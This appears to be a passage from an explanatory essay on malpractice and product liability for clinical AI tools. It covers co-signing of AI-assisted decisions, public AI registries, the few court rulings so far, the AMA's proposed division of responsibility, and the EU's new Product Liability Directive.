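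*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated a tool that prioritises chest X-rays in England's health service. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could check the patient's history and earlier images, which the tool couldn't see. Patients in the evaluation expected tolerance for errors to fall as people came to rely on the tool.

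The standard of care may also change. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that reasonable practice will come to include AI, so that a doctor could be negligent for not using it. This prediction seems most likely to come true for tasks such as mammography, where a large randomised trial supports the software, and least likely for tools that have not been independently tested.

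### What a co-signature changes

A co-signature usually adds a potential defendant. Doctors who take part in a patient's care owe that patient a duty of care, and a co-signer whose approval allows a treatment to go ahead is very probably taking part. American courts have often declined to hold doctors liable for informal advice to colleagues, but a co-signer differs in having formal power to stop the decision. No published judgment appears to have decided whether co-signers are liable for AI-assisted decisions, so this is a prediction based on other kinds of supervision.

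The co-signature doesn't release the first clinician from liability, though it may reduce that clinician's share of the damages. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the first clinician and 40% to the co-signer. Some American states would make each pay only their own share. Others would let the patient collect the full $1 million from either clinician, who could then try to recover part of it from the other. If the hospital employs both, it or its insurer will probably pay all of it, so the patient gains little from the extra defendant. A payment made for the co-signer could still hurt their job prospects, because American insurers must report malpractice payments made for an individual doctor to a federal data bank that hospitals consult when they hire.

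The law is less clear about how carefully the co-signer must check. A court would probably start with the hospital's own policy, which American judges usually admit as evidence of the standard of care without treating it as conclusive. An ambitious policy therefore creates legal risk if staff can't follow it. In the Sydney children's hospital, nurses performed the required independent check 1% of the time. If a hospital had a similar record for AI decisions, patients' lawyers could use its policy as evidence of what careful review requires and its compliance record as proof that such review hardly ever happened.

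The patient has to show that proper review would probably have prevented the harm, so even a careless co-signer is not liable if a careful one would also have missed the error. This could be hard to prove for subtle errors, because the 2026 nursing simulation implies that a second independent checker catches only about a third of what the first one missed.

A second review might still help the defence by showing care. The nearest evidence is another mock-jury study by Bernstein's group, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the study, 282 mock jurors considered the case of a patient with a suspected stroke. The software correctly flagged a brain bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was none. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain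 damage.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment that randomly assigned each juror to one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. About 75% of jurors sided with the patient in the single-reading version, compared with 53% in the double-reading version. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

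Jurors gave the radiologist credit for the procedure even though the result was the same. This is only indirect evidence about co-signing, because one person did both readings. Jurors might give more credit for a second doctor's opinion, or they might find the wrong treatment harder to excuse when two doctors and a computer were involved. The benefit may also depend on what jurors hear about the second reading. A co-signer who formed a view from the scan alone can give a much better account of the review than one who saw that the AI and the first doctor had both called the finding benign and simply signed off.

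Electronic record systems log who opened a chart and when, and in American lawsuits the patient's lawyers can usually obtain the log. A log showing that the co-signer signed eight seconds after opening a 40-image scan is worse for the defence than an ordinary missed diagnosis. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so an expert can later see which warning the doctors dismissed.

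Written reasons for a decision are worth more than a signature alone. In KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), a physician who served for two years on expert panels of the Texas Medical Board recalls that reviewers looked at what the doctor knew, what the doctor documented, and what a prudent doctor would have done. A one-line note such as "Solid on ultrasound despite the AI's benign rating, biopsy ordered" covers all three.

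Retrospective audits may leave a court with less evidence than co-signing does. Nearly every American state protects at least some of a hospital's internal quality reviews from disclosure, so that doctors will speak frankly about mistakes. A co-signature in the patient's chart is part of the treatment record and gets no such protection. A hospital lawyer might prefer retrospective audits for this reason, although they come too late to protect the first patient harmed by an error.

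### What a registry entry changes

A registry entry matters most in a claim against the hospital itself. The patient has to show that the hospital knew or should have known of a danger and failed to act reasonably. Knowledge is easy to prove if a vendor or another hospital warned the hospital directly, but if the warning was only in a public registry, the patient must argue that a reasonable hospital would have checked it.

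Few hospitals routinely consult registries, so custom currently favours the hospital. But custom doesn't always excuse a defendant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although such radios were not yet standard equipment. A registry, like a radio, is a cheap way to receive warnings. Courts have traditionally deferred more to custom in medicine than in shipping, but buying software looks more like a management decision than a medical one.

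The registry entry would have to describe the failure that caused the injury. A warning that the thyroid tool misses cancers on old ultrasound machines proves little if the clinic has new machines or a different version of the tool, or if the tool failed for some other reason. A hospital that read the warning, tested the tool on its own patients and found no problem would have a good defense.

More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after the Michigan researchers found that it missed most cases. That finding could be strong evidence against such an organisation, which could hardly claim that nobody had warned the profession. A patient would still have to prove that the missing alert affected the outcome, which is difficult if the nurses and doctors could already see every other sign of sepsis.

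The same entry probably counts for less against an individual clinician. Few doctors open a model card during a night shift, so a court is unlikely to find that a reasonable endocrinologist would have read one. But if the hospital has passed the warning on in a notice telling staff not to rely on the tool for older machines, an endocrinologist who received the notice and did so anyway will find it hard to blame the vendor.

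A registry can also protect clinicians. In Bernstein's first experiment, jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A registry could supply that figure independently of the doctor on trial, but the figure would have to match the setting where the doctor works. In the earlier invented example, the same tool's flags were right 66% of the time at a specialist centre and 19% of the time at an ordinary clinic. A jury that heard the specialist centre's figure would judge the clinic's doctor too harshly.

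Vendors can use the entry too. In its CHAI registry card, Aidoc tells users not to diagnose from the preview image in an alert. If an emergency doctor did so anyway, the company could cite that warning in its defense. But if a vendor left a known fault out of its entry, the omission would help the patient's case.

Liability gives hospitals a reason not to test their AI tools or publish the results. A hospital that tests a tool and finds a fault has created evidence that it knew about the fault, and filing the result in a public registry makes that evidence available to any lawyer. A hospital that never tests can still lose on the ground that it should have known, but that is harder to prove. Proposed registries that depend on hospitals' own results would probably receive more of them if the law barred the use of a filing against the hospital that made it, provided that the hospital acted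 on what it found.

American anti-discrimination law gives physicians another reason to check a registry entry's results by patient group. The AMA describes a federal rule that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. If an entry showed that a tool missed more cancers in Black patients, a physician would have difficulty claiming that a reasonable effort could not have found the problem. This rule is separate from malpractice law, and a patient can't simply use one in place of the other.

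### Few cases have reached a judgment

Reported court decisions on clinical AI are scarce. The best-known American one is a wrongful death case that the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the case concerned a screening tool for heart abnormalities, and that the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The patient had not signed that licence, so the licence presumably mattered as evidence of the role the company had taken on, not as a waiver of the patient's rights.

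One state supreme court's ruling doesn't bind the courts of other states. The same article quotes Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, as saying that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but he was speaking of AI in general. Many of those disputes concern chatbots or hiring software, where no licensed professional reviews the system's output before it harms someone.

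The best-known settlement came in September 2024, when the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The case didn't involve an injured patient. The state alleged that the company had overstated its product's accuracy by advertising an extremely low rate of "severe hallucinations". Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises. The case is a useful precedent for registries because it suggests that a state can act on a misleading accuracy claim before anyone proves an injury.

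Injuries may be more common than the few judgments suggest, because parties often settle malpractice claims in confidence and a patient may never learn that software contributed to the decision. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that opaque systems also make it hard to establish what caused an error and who was negligent. A lawyer with limited money will usually sue the doctor named in the chart rather than pursue a claim over the algorithm.

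### Does human review move responsibility to doctors?

In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist didn't build the tool, choose it or decide how it would display its result, but their choice is the last event before any harm. Toro-Tobon and colleagues see this as the central flaw of "clinician in the loop". The idea comes from engineering, and regulators like it partly because it allows hospitals to introduce powerful systems quickly. But it makes clinicians ultimately responsible for the software's safety. If they can't reliably catch its errors, their review does little to protect patients, but they are still blamed for the harm.

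*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how a clinic could leave its physicians too little time to review AI decisions properly. The clinic buys a system that research has found to be faster and more accurate than people, and makes its physicians "controllers" who only approve or flag the output. Since approval takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives each physician more patients. Soon they have so little time per case that they accept nearly everything. If a patient is harmed, the record shows that a physician approved the output but not how little time the schedule allowed.

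Giorgetti and colleagues use Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistakes. They accept that a court can divide damages among several defendants, but they worry that the human's share will be larger than the human's actual influence on the decision warrants, and that this partly shields the manufacturer and the hospital.

The factual half of this argument is strong. In repeated experiments, clinicians accepted a good share of bad advice, and extra training and explanations didn't prevent it. The legal half is weaker, because a doctor's signature doesn't cancel a claim against the manufacturer or the hospital, and a workload that makes review impossible is a classic example of a hospital's own negligence. But the signature does make the doctor an easier target for the patient's lawyer and someone for the other defendants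 to blame, and the Alabama decision suggests that this can be enough.

Co-signing could make matters worse if the second clinician sees the same screen for the same few seconds as the first, because that only adds another person to take the blame. It could help if the co-signer has protected time, sees the scan before the AI's answer, and can stop the decision. The co-signer then has real control, and holding that person responsible for careless work seems fair.

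There are good reasons to keep a clinician accountable. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that human oversight keeps the patient involved in the decision and brings in preferences and values that software often overlooks. A clinician may also be the only one who knows that the patient has lost ten kilos since the last scan. If nobody were answerable for ignoring such facts, clinicians would have less reason to look for them. Patients also benefit from having an identifiable, insured person to claim against, particularly when the developer is a small company that may close before the case reaches trial.

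Liability encourages care only where care can make a difference. Holding endocrinologists liable for missing an error that almost none of them could see will lead to more biopsies without making them better at spotting such errors. According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA has suggested putting responsibility on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. By that test, the vendor should be liable for a fault in the training data, the hospital for running the tool on ultrasound machines it was never tested on, and the endocrinologist for ignoring an obviously solid nodule.

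Professional bodies disagree about who should be liable. Ehrenfeld told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools, whereas the AMA wants shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians and thought hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly should bear some of the liability. The federation's principles guide medical licensing boards but don't determine the outcome of malpractice cases.

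*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability from professional accountability because a board can discipline a doctor who signs without looking even if no patient is harmed, and a court can order a hospital to pay even if no doctor deserves discipline. Utah applied this distinction in its prescription pilot by promising not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, while leaving patients free to sue.

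In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

### The AMA's division and vendors' contracts

In late October 2026 the AMA published its own division of responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it gives distinct duties to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA reasons, much as Toro-Tobon and colleagues do, that much of what makes a tool safe or dangerous is outside a physician's control, so physicians shouldn't have to act as the barrier between the software and the patient.

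Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which require the customer to cover the vendor's losses. If a patient wins $1 million from the developer of the thyroid tool, the hospital may have to reimburse the developer, even if the fault lay entirely in the code. The patient still gets the money, but the developer no longer has a financial reason to fix the fault.

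A disclaimer, by contrast, states that the tool only informs and that the user makes every medical decision. The physician in KevinMD argues that such terms protect the vendor and can hurt the doctor, who has agreed in writing that the judgment was theirs alone. In this physician's experience, medical boards never ask about the terms of service. A large hospital group can negotiate both kinds of clause, but a single doctor who clicks "accept" on a note-taking app can't.

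Two weeks later, according to Bettelheim and Owens, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants it held responsible for the harmful errors that result.

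None of these proposals is law yet. Those on insurance and compulsory use are sensible, because they put the cost on those who choose the tool. The AMA gives the example of a recommendation that looks plausible but rests on incomplete laboratory results or an old diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. The proposal to shield physicians who use a tool "as intended" is more doubtful. The intended use of most tools includes a clinician's review, so the shield's effect would depend on whether a doctor who approved 200 outputs without reading them met that condition. If so, the law would remove much of the reason to review anything. The AMA also represents the physicians the shield would protect, and it had asked for limits on their liability for AI errors in an earlier submission on federal AI policy.

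### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has chosen to make claims against manufacturers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces rules from 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It settles the question that still divides American courts, since it expressly defines software as a product, whether the software comes inside a device, runs in the cloud or stands alone. (Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.)

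Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider, among other things, how the product may change as it continues to learn. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

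Patients rarely have the evidence to prove a defect in software, so the directive helps them in two steps:

1. A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned.

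If the technology's complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link, the court can presume either or both, provided that the patient shows them to be likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. American patients already have broad rights to demand documents in a lawsuit, so the disclosure rule is a bigger change for Europe than it would be for the United States. The presumptions go beyond what most American plaintiffs get.

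Two further rules address the worry about liability sponges. First, a manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the injury. If a defective thyroid tool misses a cancer and two doctors approve the result, the patient can still claim full damages from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the doctors or their hospital under national law. Second, the manufacturer can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the patient. A licence that leaves every decision to the doctor would therefore give the manufacturer much less protection than the one in Alabama did.

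A manufacturer will argue that a tool designed for a specialist's review can be safe without being right every time. This argument has some merit, because a tool's intended use affects how much safety people may expect. If the manufacturer discloses that the tool misses 10% of cancers, one missed cancer doesn't prove a defect. The dispute will then be about whether a 10% miss rate was acceptable, or whether the tool did much worse on patients like the claimant. Independent test results in a registry would help either side answer those questions.

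Hospitals can count as manufacturers too. The directive covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, which seems to include a hospital that builds its own risk score. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A hospital that retrains a vendor's model on its own patients should check whether the retraining counts as such a modification.

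The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new ones. The date and version number in a registry entry could therefore determine which law governs an injury.

Patients can't rely on a directive against a company until their member state has passed a national law to implement it. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of such a law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law, so patients there may have to wait for some of the new rights.

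Nothing comparable exists for claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bringing fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A European patient who blames a co-signer for not looking, or a hospital for ignoring a registry warning, must still prove fault under national law. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, holding a radiologist liable requires harm, fault, and a clear causal link between the two.
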